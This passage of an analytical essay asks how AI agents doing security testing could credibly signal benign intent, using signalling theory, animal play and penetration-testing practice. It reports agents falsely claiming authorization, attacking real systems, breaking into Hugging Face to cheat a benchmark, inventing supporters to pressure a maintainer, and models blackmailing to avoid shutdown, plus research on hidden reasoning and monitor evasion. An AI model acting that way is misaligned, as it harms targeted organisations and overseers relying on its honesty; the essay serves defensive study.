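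Better evidence for the general approach comes from simpler tests. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, then compared the answers to see when the hint had changed them. They trained a detector on the models' activations and tested it on cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the detector identified the affected answers more accurately than a language model that had read the full text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the detector did about as well as the language model did with the full text.

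The detector could be trained on the quiz because the truth was known. There is no known truth for Mythos 5's run, because nobody can rerun it to find out what the model "really" believed, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a defender facing somebody else's agent doesn't have.

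### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

The usual way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant hints in quiz questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are approximate, since different ways of classifying the same responses can shift the overall rate by almost 13 percentage points.

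Young also searched for keywords in the models' reasoning and final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers are also shorter and leave out a good deal for innocent reasons. The cause hardly matters to the target of an agent's actions, who will normally see only the agent's message and not its more informative reasoning.

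A model's written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models on science questions that each could otherwise answer correctly, adding hints that pointed to wrong answers. Some hints gave the wrong answer in a tag beside the question. All eleven models followed these more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. Other hints required a calculation to decode, and most models followed these without mentioning them only about as often as expected by chance. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the difficult hints, but it nearly always said so.

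The experiment can't show whether a model ignored a difficult hint because it couldn't decode it or because it was unwilling to use it, and no one instructed the models to hide what they were doing. Within those limits, the result is encouraging for an investigator who can read an agent's reasoning, because planning a long intrusion takes steps that the agent will probably have to write down. But the agent can assume it has permission without working anything out. That may be why Opus 4.7 described its attack in detail but almost never examined whether it had the right to carry it out, although the quiz results can't establish this.

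A reason that a model states in its reasoning may also have little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The models sometimes wrote that their survival came first. When the researchers removed such statements and kept them from reappearing, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. So a sinister statement of motive is no more reliable than a reassuring one, and a defender who finds either in a log should give more weight to the plan the agent was following.

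### Asking who gave permission

A bare claim of authorization was almost useless as evidence in these incidents. Opus 4.7 made the claim in three-quarters of samples and was wrong every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 from the fourth incident, in January 2026, made it in every sample and was also wrong. Neither model had to give any evidence for its claim.

Asking an agent where its permission came from forces it to be specific. Opus 4.7 withdrew its claim to have permission when asked. Opus 4.6 did not, and always cited the exercise when Anthropic asked what gave it the authority. Even that answer is useful to a receiver, who can reject it without judging the agent's sincerity, because the organisers of an exercise have no power to permit an attack on somebody else's machine.

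A hostile agent can name a source that sounds better than its real one, so its answer is only a lead. As with a copied label, the receiver has to check independently, either with whoever the agent names or, if the receiver owns the target, in its own records.

The question may be most useful to the agent's own principal, who can ask it before any harm occurs. Opus 4.7 almost never raised it unprompted but answered correctly when a person asked. Before an agent uses each new system, an operator could require it to name who authorized the access and for which actions. Anthropic did not test such a rule. Mythos 5 tended to argue its way out of awkward questions, so the operator should probably check the answers against a list the agent can't edit.

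Newer models give better answers. Anthropic put similar questions to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 using the older models' transcripts, and both acknowledged nearly every time that the reasoning was biased. Mythos 5.1 was also the most likely to recognise that the systems were real, though it missed this in about a third of its answers on the Mythos 5 transcript. Both models were judging another model's conduct, which may be easier than judging their own.

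## When is a signal of benign intent worth believing?

Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied how a receiver can tell an honest claim from a false one that sounds the same, though mostly outside computing. They broadly agree that a receiver should believe a signal only to the extent that honest senders are more likely to send it than dishonest ones, but they have disagreed, sometimes sharply, about what stops dishonest senders from sending it.

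### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform the receiver. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver benefits more from the exchange when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

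A made-up example shows why vagueness helps. Suppose the harmlessness of a network scan is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a defender gives each scan freedom equal to its estimated harmlessness. The operator knows the true value but always wants 0.1 more freedom than that. Exact reports are useless because every operator would add 0.1. But two coarse reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", work. The defender responds to them with the averages, 0.15 and 0.65. An operator whose scan has a true value of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so operators below 0.3 prefer the low report and operators above it prefer the high one. The more extra freedom operators want, the lower the dividing line has to be. Once they want 0.25 extra, no dividing line works and the defender learns nothing from the reports.

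According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, if sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing from the message. An authorized tester and the company that hired it are close to the first case, and an intruder and its victim are close to the second. But the defender doesn't know which of them is talking, and the intruder can say whatever the tester would say.

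The best-known illustration is *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a mock internet standard published on 1 April and better known as RFC 3514. The header of each packet of internet traffic had one unused bit, which Bellovin proposed to make the "evil bit". Attackers would set it to 1 and everyone else would leave it at 0. Firewalls would have to drop every packet marked 1 and let all others through. Researchers scanning other people's machines for a benign project would have to leave the bit at 0. In the section on security, Bellovin concedes that the defences "depend critically on the evil bit being set properly".

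An attacker gains a great deal and loses nothing by leaving the bit at 0. A "benign bit" would have the same problem, and so would a line of text such as hackerbot-claw's description of itself as a research agent.

A 1 would be more believable than a 0 because firewalls drop packets marked 1, so nobody has much reason to mark their own traffic that way falsely. Similarly, an honest tester could use a label that only gives the defender someone to call. An intruder would have little reason to forge such a label, but could still do so to waste the defender's time.

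### Why lying has to cost more than honesty

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying costs the sender nothing, to verifiable disclosure, where senders can keep quiet but can't lie because the receiver can check whatever they disclose. Between these extremes, senders can lie, but at a cost. Cryptographic credentials are meant to move some of an agent's claims towards the verifiable end. The credibility of its other claims depends on how much a lie costs and who bears that cost.

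*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer who cannot observe ability could learn about it from an applicant's education. In its example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. A quantity y of education costs y for Group I but only y/2 for Group II, who find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

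A Group I worker who gets the required education, y*, nets 2 − y*, and one who skips it nets 1, so Group I workers skip it if y* is more than 1. A Group II worker who gets it nets 2 − y*/2, which beats 1 as long as y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. The sorting works because the same education costs Group I more than Group II. If it cost both groups the same, either everyone would get it or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing.

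Expense alone does not prove that an agent is benign. Suppose every agent had to pay a fee or solve a computationally demanding puzzle before it could scan a network. Attackers would face the same requirement as testers, and those who expected to steal something valuable would be more willing to meet it, so the rule would drive away honest testers first.

In Spence's example, extra expense can also be wasted. If the employer raises the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9, the cost to Group II workers rises from 0.55 to 0.95, but the employer learns nothing more.

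Biologists have argued over this point for half a century. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that a display such as the peacock's tail is convincing because it is a burden. A male that has survived despite it has passed a test, which Zahavi called "a simple way to exclude bluff". This idea became known as the handicap principle, and biologists widely accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

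Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want to discard the handicap principle entirely. They argue that Grafen misread his own model. In it, a given display burdens a weak male more than a strong one, and a weak male that exaggerated would lose more than he gained. That potential loss keeps the signal honest, regardless of how much an honest male loses by displaying, which in later models can be nothing. Another model that biologists had counted as support for the principle turned out to depend on differences in benefit. In that model, signals can stay honest because the response is worth more to some senders than to others. Many honest signals do burden the sender, but it doesn't follow that the burden is what keeps them honest. The paper also reports that no one has found clear evidence that honest signals are more wasteful than they need to be.

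Számadó and his colleagues are promoting a rival theory, and they are a little hard on Zahavi. His paper did say that only the best males could bear the handicap, and it presented his cases as a way of looking at the facts, not as proof. But they are right on the point that matters for AI agents, which is that a signal can be good even if honest senders lose nothing by sending it, provided that liars would lose a lot. Anyone designing a signal of benign intent should try to create that difference, and shouldn't be impressed by how much a sender has sacrificed.

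### Paying in advance, or only for a broken promise

Governments face a similar problem when they want other governments to believe them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

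The finding about bluffing is fragile. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising spends money that can't be recovered and also makes the army more likely to win. When he included both effects in a model, bluffing became possible again.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives much the same general rule as the biologists. A credible signal has to disadvantage a hypothetical dishonest sender, but it needn't disadvantage an honest one. Tied hands fit the rule well, because a sender who means to keep the promise never incurs the penalty for breaking it. An honest sender can therefore promise a very large penalty, and a small one starts to look suspicious. A defender may reasonably wonder why an agent's operator will accept only a token fine for misconduct.

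Yoder's main argument is that convincing a rival that one is willing to fight is easier than convincing it that one is harmless, because most ways of showing harmlessness also harm the harmless. A peaceful state that disarms, for example, becomes vulnerable to every other state. Honest senders therefore send weak signals, which dishonest ones can copy without giving up much. Penetration testers face a similar problem. Announcing a covert test spoils it, and a tester who gives up the more dangerous techniques will find fewer weaknesses.

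Two of Yoder's other difficulties also apply to agents, though only by analogy, since he writes about states. A state that is weak but growing has good reason to cooperate until it is strong, whatever it intends to do afterwards. An intruder with a small foothold is in a similar position, so an agent's good behaviour with little access is poor evidence of what it would do with more. Observers also often can't tell which of a sender's goals explains an act of restraint. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face left most customer data alone, but probably only because it wouldn't have helped them cheat on a benchmark.

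In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four possible mechanisms. The examples here apply them to someone who runs a testing agent.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | In advance, whatever happens | Paying an outside firm to audit the agent |
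| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Staffing a telephone line for defenders throughout the test |
| Reducible | In advance, but good conduct earns some of it back | Leaving a deposit |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | Signing a contract with a penalty for leaving the agreed scope |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find such signals. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made signals more credible than costless ones only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when low. The experiments measured what people believe, which isn't always what they should believe, but the results suggest that a modest deposit could persuade a defender where a modest fee would not.

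### How much copying can a signal survive?

A defender with an alarm on the screen can't inspect anybody's incentives. What it can try to estimate is how often attackers send the same signal as testers. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a defender faces 1,000 alarming events, of which 50 are authorized tests and 950 are attacks. Of the tests, 95% carry a signal of benign intent, or 47.5 on average. Let c be the share of attackers who copy it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an event with the signal is a test is

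47.5 / (47.5 + 950c), which simplifies to 0.05 / (0.05 + c).

| Share of attackers who copy the signal | Attacks carrying the signal | Probability that a signalled event is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 95 | 33.3% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 83.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.475 | 99.0% |

Without any signal, an event has a 5% chance of being a test. If 95% of tests carry a signal and 90% of attackers copy it, an event with the signal still has only a 5.3% chance of being a test. The evil bit, an April Fools' proposal for malicious packets to label themselves, has the same weakness because attackers can leave the bit unset, as benign senders do. If only 1% of attackers copy the signal, the chance rises to 83.3%.

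Whether 83.3% is enough depends on what the defender stands to lose. Let p be the probability that the event is a test, L the loss from admitting an attack, and B the loss from blocking a test. Standing down costs (1 − p)L on average, and continuing to block costs pB. The defender should stand down only when (1 − p)L is less than pB, which means when

p > L / (L + B).

If admitting an attack is 100 times as bad as blocking a test (L = 100, B = 1), the defender should stand down only when the event is at least 99.0% likely to be a test (100/101). The signal can provide that much confidence only if at most one in 2,000 attackers copies it. If admitting an attack is only ten times as bad, the limit is one in 200. With L at 100, the defender should keep blocking even when the event is 83.3% likely to be a test, because the expected loss is 16.7 from standing down and 0.83 from blocking.

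The defender can also keep blocking and phone whoever is supposed to be running the test. Suppose the call always produces the right answer and adds a loss of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from blocking a test. Blocking without calling has an expected loss of pB, so the call is worth making once p is above 10%. The signal raises p above 10% even if nearly 45% of attackers copy it, which is about 900 times the copying rate at which it would justify standing down.

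When a call is possible, it is also harder to justify standing down without one. The alternative is now to call, with a loss of only 0.1, so standing down without calling is justified only if p exceeds 99.9%. Real calls are less reliable than this calculation assumes, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

The share of alerts that are real attacks matters as much as the signal. Real attacks were so rare among Fishbein's AI-related alerts that, before any signal, an alert there has a 99.98% chance of not being a real attack, which is already above the 99.0% threshold.

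A good signal also makes things worse for honest agents that lack it. When 1% of attackers copy the signal, the chance that an event without it is a test falls from 5% to about 0.27%. Spence found the same effect in his model of the job market. Without signalling, every worker earns the average, but once Group II has diplomas, Group I earns only 1. An independent researcher who can't obtain the accepted signal would look more like a criminal than before.

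The least reliable term in this calculation is c, the copying rate, because it will rise once defenders begin to stand down in response to the signal. A low rate in last year's logs therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in the future. The defender needs a reason to believe that attackers would still not benefit from copying the signal.

### A bond that liars forfeit

An operator could give others a financial reason to believe its agent's signal by depositing a bond with a third party, which would pay it to the victim if the agent turned out to be an intruder. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker gains 10,000 from a successful deception and that the third party catches 30% of attackers. If attackers keep what they have stolen and care only about the average outcome, a bond of size F deters them when their expected loss, 0.3F, is more than 10,000. The bond therefore has to be above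 33,333.

An honest tester loses the bond only if the third party makes a mistake. If it wrongly penalises 1% of honest testers, each of them expects to lose about 333, a thirtieth of the attacker's expected loss. A tester will accept this if recognition is worth more than that to them.

The figure of thirty is the 30% chance that the third party penalises an attacker divided by the 1% chance that it penalises an honest tester. It depends only on how well the third party tells the two apart, so a larger bond doesn't improve it. If the third party caught only 3% of attackers, the bond would have to exceed 333,333, and the honest tester's expected loss would rise to about 3,333. If it penalised honest testers as often as attackers, no bond would separate them. Someone still has to investigate what happened, which was the defender's original problem, but the investigator has more time and can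 look at what the agent did with its access.

The bond also has to grow with the value of the target. If a break-in is worth a million, the same catch rate requires a bond of more than 3.3 million, and an honest tester has to raise that much money before starting work, even if nearly all of it comes back. A signed promise to pay would tie up less cash, but it is worthless if the signer used a false name, whereas the third party already holds a deposit.

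### Where agents strain the theory

Spence counted time and mental effort among the costs of education, and many everyday signals among people depend on them. A careful letter or a long record of useful contributions suggests that someone cared enough to do the work. Agents can produce this kind of evidence with very little effort. The agent that AISI found pressing an open-source maintainer had invented several supporters in one run. An attacker can also use the same model as an honest tester, in which case no task is harder for one agent than for the other.

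Spence also distinguished signals, which a sender can change, from indices, such as age, which it can't. A stranger contacted by an agent over the internet can seldom rely on indices, because the agent's operator can change its name, its writing style and even its apparent history.

Reputation works poorly for a related reason. Spence limited his theory to senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he used the cost of education as a substitute. Throwaway agents are an extreme case of such senders. Blocking an agent or publishing its name does little to deter an operator who can start another in seconds under a different name. A tied-hands signal therefore works only if someone will still be around to bear the penalty.

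The principal has money and a reputation to protect, but a penalty on the principal affects an agent only through how the principal trains, limits and supervises it. If Anthropic had posted a bond before Mythos 5's run, the bond probably wouldn't have stopped the model from publishing its malicious package, because the model was treating the internet as a simulation. But the bond might have persuaded Anthropic to check beforehand whether the test machines were online.

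The penalty can also fall on the wrong principal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal. If the customer had posted a bond covering access from that machine, an innocent company could have lost the bond. A criminal using stolen credentials would likewise be risking somebody else's money.

A deeper mismatch is that senders in these models know whether they are honest, while a principal can be sincerely wrong about what its agent will do. A costly signal can screen out only the principals who know they are lying. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would have posted bonds for their testing agents in good faith. At best, then, a bond is evidence of the principal's intent and a reason for the principal to be careful, but not evidence of how the agent will behave.

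Most existing work on costly signals in AI is about principals. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost to governments and AI companies in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They class public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continued verification of AI systems over the years as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Their case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' release of language models.

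One definition of a costly signal is a signal whose sender loses something if it fails to follow through. This describes tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears either way. Tied hands is also the more useful idea for agents, because the loss falls on a sender who breaks a promise. But the breach may go unnoticed, and a defender learns very little about the agent now scanning its network from a public promise to test a model.

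Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warn that companies may weigh such costs differently from governments, or from firms in other industries. Testers differ even more from one another in how they weigh them. Forfeiting a bond of 33,333 would be negligible for a leading AI developer but could put an independent researcher out of business. A uniform bond would therefore put the least pressure on the organisations whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

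## How do animals show that a bite is play?

Playing animals face a problem much like the penetration tester's. Young dogs chase, pin and bite one another both in play and in fights, so a puppy treated this way has to work out whether the other dog is playing. Animals usually solve this problem without written agreements or third parties to vouch for them.

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) describes watching two young monkeys at the San Francisco zoo in 1952. Their actions resembled combat but weren't quite the same, and it was clear to him, and apparently to the monkeys, that they weren't fighting. He concluded that they must be exchanging signals that meant "this is play". He called this metacommunication, because it is communication about how to interpret other communication.

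Bateson wrote that "the playful nip denotes the bite", but it does not denote what the bite would. A real bite means an attack, while a nip resembles a bite but doesn't mean an attack. A clenched fist also refers to a blow that hasn't happened, but as a threat. An act's resemblance to an attack is therefore not enough to show what it means. Animals that can recognise a signal as a signal can also fake or distrust one.

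The shared understanding can also break down. Bateson cites a peace ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side was free to strike the other. If people mistook the ritual blows for real ones, the ceremony became a battle. Bateson based his theory on casual observation and other people's fieldwork, and only later did researchers count what playing animals do.

### Bows beside rough bites

The best-studied play signal is the play bow, in which a dog crouches on its forelegs with its hindquarters raised, sometimes wagging its tail or barking. Bekoff (1995), in *Play Signals as Punctuation*, asked whether bows during play cluster around actions that a partner could misread. The riskiest of these was the bite-shake, in which the animal bites and rapidly shakes its head from side to side, as dogs and their relatives also do in fights and with prey. He compared it with three milder actions: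 mouthing, biting without shaking, and standing over the partner.

| Animals | Bows just before a bite-shake | Bows just after one | Total | Bows just before or after the milder actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (10 adults, 4 puppies) | 43% | 31% | 74% | 14.8% |
| Wolf pups (4) | 38% | 41% | 79% | 15.3% |
| Coyote pups (4) | 48% | 44% | 92% | 5.7% |

Bekoff compared the bow to punctuation because it seems to clarify the action next to it. Coyote pups fight over rank much more than the other two species do at that age, so their play needs more clarifying. He mentioned one dominant female who tried 40 times to start a chase with her brother and succeeded once, the only time she bowed first.

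Two later studies found something different. *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs* (Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts, 2016) analysed 414 bows by 16 dogs, recording what both animals did immediately before and after each one. If bows excuse rough play, the bowing dog should be the rougher of the two around the bow, but it wasn't. Bowing dogs bit 27 times before the bow and 26 times after it, while their partners bit 12 times before and 34 times after. Most often, both dogs were standing still before the bow and became active after it, often with the bowing dog running away and the other chasing it. Byosiere and colleagues concluded that the bow restarts play after a pause.

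*Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies* (Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues, 2016) then examined 136 bows by ten dog puppies and 69 by fifteen wolf puppies. The dog puppies largely matched the adults. The wolf puppies' bows didn't get their partners moving. There was a faint hint of Bekoff's pattern in the wolves, since the bowing puppies bit 13 times before bows and 7 times after.

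Neither later study recorded a bite-shake next to a bow, so neither could directly test Bekoff's main finding. Age may explain the absence. Bekoff's pups were three to seven weeks old, younger than any in the later studies, and bite-shakes seem to disappear as puppies grow up. He reported no difference between adult dogs and puppies, but did not say how many observations came from each. The newer data are also limited, because one dog performed 190 of the 414 adult bows. On balance, a bow looks like an invitation to keep playing, and very young animals may need that invitation most around their roughest bites.

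In the studies by Byosiere and her colleagues, dogs were also careful to bow when their partner could see them. The two dogs could see each other in 409 of the 414 adult bows, and in three of the other five, the bowing dog barked.

### When the partner answers

Many primates have a play face, an open-mouthed expression related to human laughter, and dogs have a relaxed open mouth that works in a similar way. Playmates often copy these signals. *Rapid mimicry and emotional contagion in domestic dogs* (Palagi, Nicotra and Cordoni, 2015) compared how 21 dogs responded in the first second after seeing different actions. The dogs bowed more often after seeing a bow than after seeing a jump, and opened their mouths more often after seeing an open mouth than after a bite.

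A partner's response to a play signal may matter more than the signal itself. *The development of play face mimicry* cites research on chimpanzees and gorillas in which longer play was associated with copied play faces, not merely with the presence of a play face. *In Play We Trust* reports a similar link between mimicry and the length of play in geladas, a species of monkey. Copying may confirm that the partner has understood and wants to continue. However, these are correlations, and animals that already get on well might copy each other more and also play longer.

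Quick copying may also be hard to fake. Researchers regard it as automatic, and *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals* notes that people sometimes respond more slowly when they produce an expression deliberately. If the same is true of other animals, copying an expression within a second would be fairly good evidence of a playful mood, but none of these studies tested whether an animal could fake it.

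### Restraint within the fight

A bow accompanies a bite, but much of what reassures the partner is how the animal bites. Bekoff reports that coyote pups' bites to the body were shorter in play than in fights. Rats also aim at different parts of the body in play and in fights. Kisko (2014) reports in *The role of 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations as play signals in rats* that a playful rat goes for the nape of its partner's neck and nuzzles it, whereas a rat in a serious fight bites the lower back, flanks or face.

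Animals also self-handicap, holding back their full strength or putting themselves in vulnerable positions. A dominant dog may let a weaker one get on top. In role reversal, the attacker and defender swap places, then swap back. A winning rat may move in ways that make it easier for its partner to counterattack. Signals and restraint seem to go together. Earlier research cited by Byosiere and colleagues found that within a pair of adult dogs, the one that self-handicapped more also bowed more.

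Restraint is better evidence of play than a bow because it gives up something that a real attacker wants. Rolling over is a credible signal because a dog that is trying to win a fight loses its advantage by doing it, while a dog that wants to play loses very little. The evidence is still imperfect, since a much stronger animal can safely give up an advantage and take it back a moment later.

### When play becomes a real fight

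Sergio Pellis, a neuroscientist who supervised Kisko's thesis, and other researchers describe two ways play fights go wrong. One partner can push too hard for an advantage, or the other can fail to recognise a playful action as playful. The risk is higher among adult male rats that don't know each other, because they use rough play to establish which is dominant. Kisko explains that play becomes gentler once they settle this, but can turn into serious fighting if they don't.

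Rats make many ultrasonic calls while they play, at around 50 kHz. To find out whether the calls matter, Kisko cut the nerves to the larynx in six of 24 male rats, which left them unable to call. As juveniles, the mute rats could still play without it turning into a fight. In an earlier experiment, though, pairs of mute rats had played less than usual.

The results were different when the rats were about three months old. Six males that could call each met two strangers, one mute and one able to call. The pairs with a mute rat made more attacks on the face or hindquarters and showed more signs of aggression overall. Burke, Kisko and colleagues analysed recordings from this experiment in *Avoiding escalation from play to aggression in adult male rats* and found that only the pairs with a mute rat escalated to serious biting. The most dangerous moment came when two rats reared up and pushed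 each other. The winner bit the loser in 76% of these contests when one rat was mute, but never when both could call. The pairs that could call made many calls of a steady, relatively low pitch during the contests.

This is stronger evidence than a count of bows because the researchers removed the signal and saw what changed. But the sample was small, and both analyses used the same encounters, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. It's also unclear what the calls mean. Kisko, Wöhr and colleagues describe them in *From Play to Aggression* as signals of both play and appeasement. A rat that calls during a shoving match might be signaling that it is only playing, or it might be giving in.

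### Do cheats lose their playmates?

A bow takes almost no effort, so an animal could bow to bring a partner close and then attack. An article in Scientific American argues that animals prevent this by quickly ostracising those that play unfairly or send dishonest signals. It cites Bekoff's long-term field research on coyotes, in which juveniles that didn't play fair often left their pack and were up to four times more likely to die than those that stayed.

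Science News Explores gives a different account of what appears to be the same research, a seven-year study in Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. It reports that pups that don't play form fewer social bonds and are more likely to leave, and that many of those that leave die sooner. But not playing isn't the same as cheating. A pup might not play because it is ill, timid or low in rank, any of which could also lead it to leave. Even if unfair pups leave more often, this doesn't show that their playmates drove them out, and the higher death rate may simply reflect the danger of living alone.

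The coyote data are therefore weak evidence that punishment keeps play signals honest. A proper test would check whether other pups accept the next invitation less often from a pup that bowed and then attacked than from an honest pup. Bekoff's case of a dominant female whose brother ignored her until she bowed suggests that pups are wary of a partner that doesn't signal, but it doesn't show how they treat one that signals falsely.

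A simpler explanation is that playmates seldom have much reason to lie. Play is rewarding in itself, and both animals lose it if one attacks. A signal can then be believable even though sending it takes no effort or risk, as with cheap talk between people who want the same thing. According to Bekoff, coyotes typically play only after they have settled which of them is dominant, which removes one motive for a false bow.

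Shared interest explains the adult rats less easily, because they were strangers competing for rank. But even rivals usually both benefit from avoiding injury. That may be enough to make a calming signal worth sending and heeding, even if cheats aren't punished.

### What an AI agent could borrow

None of these researchers was writing about software, so any lesson for AI agents is an analogy. If Bekoff is right about young animals, a signal is most useful immediately before or after an action that a partner could misread. A tester's announcement on Monday morning may not help a defender who sees an agent copying passwords on Wednesday night. The agent's operator could instead notify a contact at the target just before each alarming step, or straight afterwards if something unexpected happens. The contact would still have to check who sent the message, because good timing doesn't make it harder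 to forge.

The research on pauses and mimicry suggests a stronger arrangement, in which the agent stops before a risky step and continues only when the target's owner replies. An intruder can send any announcement, but it can't easily produce the owner's reply, and waiting for one gives the defender time to shut it out. The reply also gives the agent permission, which an announcement can't do. In a covert test, the few people who know about it could reply.

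Self-handicapping suggests that an agent testing a system's security could show benign intent by accepting limits that an intruder couldn't. For example, the agent might work only through a connection that the defender can cut at any time, and prove that it has reached a database by reading a planted marker instead of customer records. An intruder who kept to both limits would get nothing worth stealing. Some limits would also make a test less useful, a tradeoff that human testers already have to negotiate with their clients.

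The defender also has to see the restraint in time to take it into account. A puppy can, because it feels at once that a bite is gentle, but Hugging Face's staff could not.

Excluding cheats is harder to copy because an AI agent, unlike a coyote that attacks its playmates, can return under a new name. Exclusion would therefore have to apply to the agent's principal.

### What playmates have that strangers lack

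Littermates meet every day, so each can compare a partner's signals with what that partner did last time, whereas a defender may encounter an agent only once. Playmates are also nearly always in view of each other when they signal, but some of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 weren't watching.

A playmate can usually also end the game by walking away or refusing to join in, and a slightly rough bite does little lasting harm, so an animal can reasonably accept an invitation to play on weak evidence. A company can't walk away from its own servers, and by the time it has seen what an agent does with a stolen password, it may be too late to prevent the damage. It therefore needs better evidence before it lets the agent in than a dog needs before it accepts a play bow.

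The animal that receives a play signal can also agree to the game, whereas in a covert penetration test, the staff who would see a signal aren't the managers who gave permission.

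## How do penetration testers prove that they are allowed?

Human penetration testers have long had to deal with staff who notice an attack without knowing that managers permitted it. They handle this mostly with paperwork. They agree on the terms with the client before the test, and on site they carry a signed letter with the phone number of someone who can confirm it. Anyone can forge a letter, so its main use is to get a suspicious guard to call and check.

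### What tester and client settle beforehand

Two guides set out the usual steps. The NIST guide that distinguishes overt from covert tests includes a template for rules of engagement. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which security practitioners wrote, covers much the same ground. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes the product of a good test as evidence of how far a capable attacker could get within agreed limits, so the work begins with setting those limits.

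The client lists the internet addresses, domain names and buildings it wants tested, and the tester checks that they belong to the client. PTES requires this check before any attack begins, because one wrong digit in an address range can send the attack to a stranger. Testers can catch many such mistakes by looking at registration records. These records aren't always enough, because a client that rents its servers from a cloud company may also need that company's permission.

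The two sides then write down what the testers may do and when. They might allow password guessing but forbid anything likely to crash a server, or restrict the riskier steps to a weekend. They also list what is off limits, such as a hospital's patient monitors. NIST's template includes a question about how the organisation will tell the testers' machines from its own. For tests over the internet, the answer is usually a list of the source addresses the testers will use.

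PTES recommends listing at least two ways to reach each emergency contact at any hour and noting whether that person may discuss the test. NIST's template adds conditions for stopping the test, what happens if it causes damage or a real attacker appears while it is running, and how the testers may resume. The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client both sign. Under PTES, testing doesn't start until the client has signed.

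Testers who enter buildings carry a short version of their authorisation, known in the trade as a "get out of jail free" letter. It names the testers, the places and the dates, and lists officials to call. A careful guard calls those officials through the organisation's switchboard instead of using the numbers on the letter.

None of this paperwork shows intent. A dishonest tester with a valid letter could still keep a copy of whatever they find. Clients rely on contract penalties and the firm's reputation to prevent that.

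### Who tells the defenders that it is a test?

When a defender notices something suspicious during a covert test, someone has to find out whether the testers did it, a process called deconfliction. The defender reports the details, such as the time of a login, its source address and the machine it reached, to a manager, who passes them to one of the few people who know about the test. That person asks the testers, who check their own log for the login. If it isn't there, the defenders have a real intruder. If it is, they can stand down or, in some tests, carry on as if the attack were real.

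When defenders ask whether a suspicious login is part of a test, the answer has to be about that particular login. If the answer were only "Yes, we have a test on this week", a criminal who broke in the same week could be mistaken for a tester. Testers therefore log what they did, from which address and at what time, and a gap in the log can waste hours of the defenders' time.

Banks have the most developed version of this arrangement. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018 and revised in 2025, governs simulated attacks on the live systems of financial firms. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Under TIBER-EU, a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the defenders don't. Its members sit near the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so an alarm should reach one of them before anybody disconnects the payment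 system or calls the police. The control team answers to a test manager from the financial authority. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the team has to keep the test secret from the defenders throughout.

However, the control team can vouch for a test only within its own organisation. It has no standing with a neighbour whose systems the test accidentally reaches, or with police who believe the building belongs to someone else.

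### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

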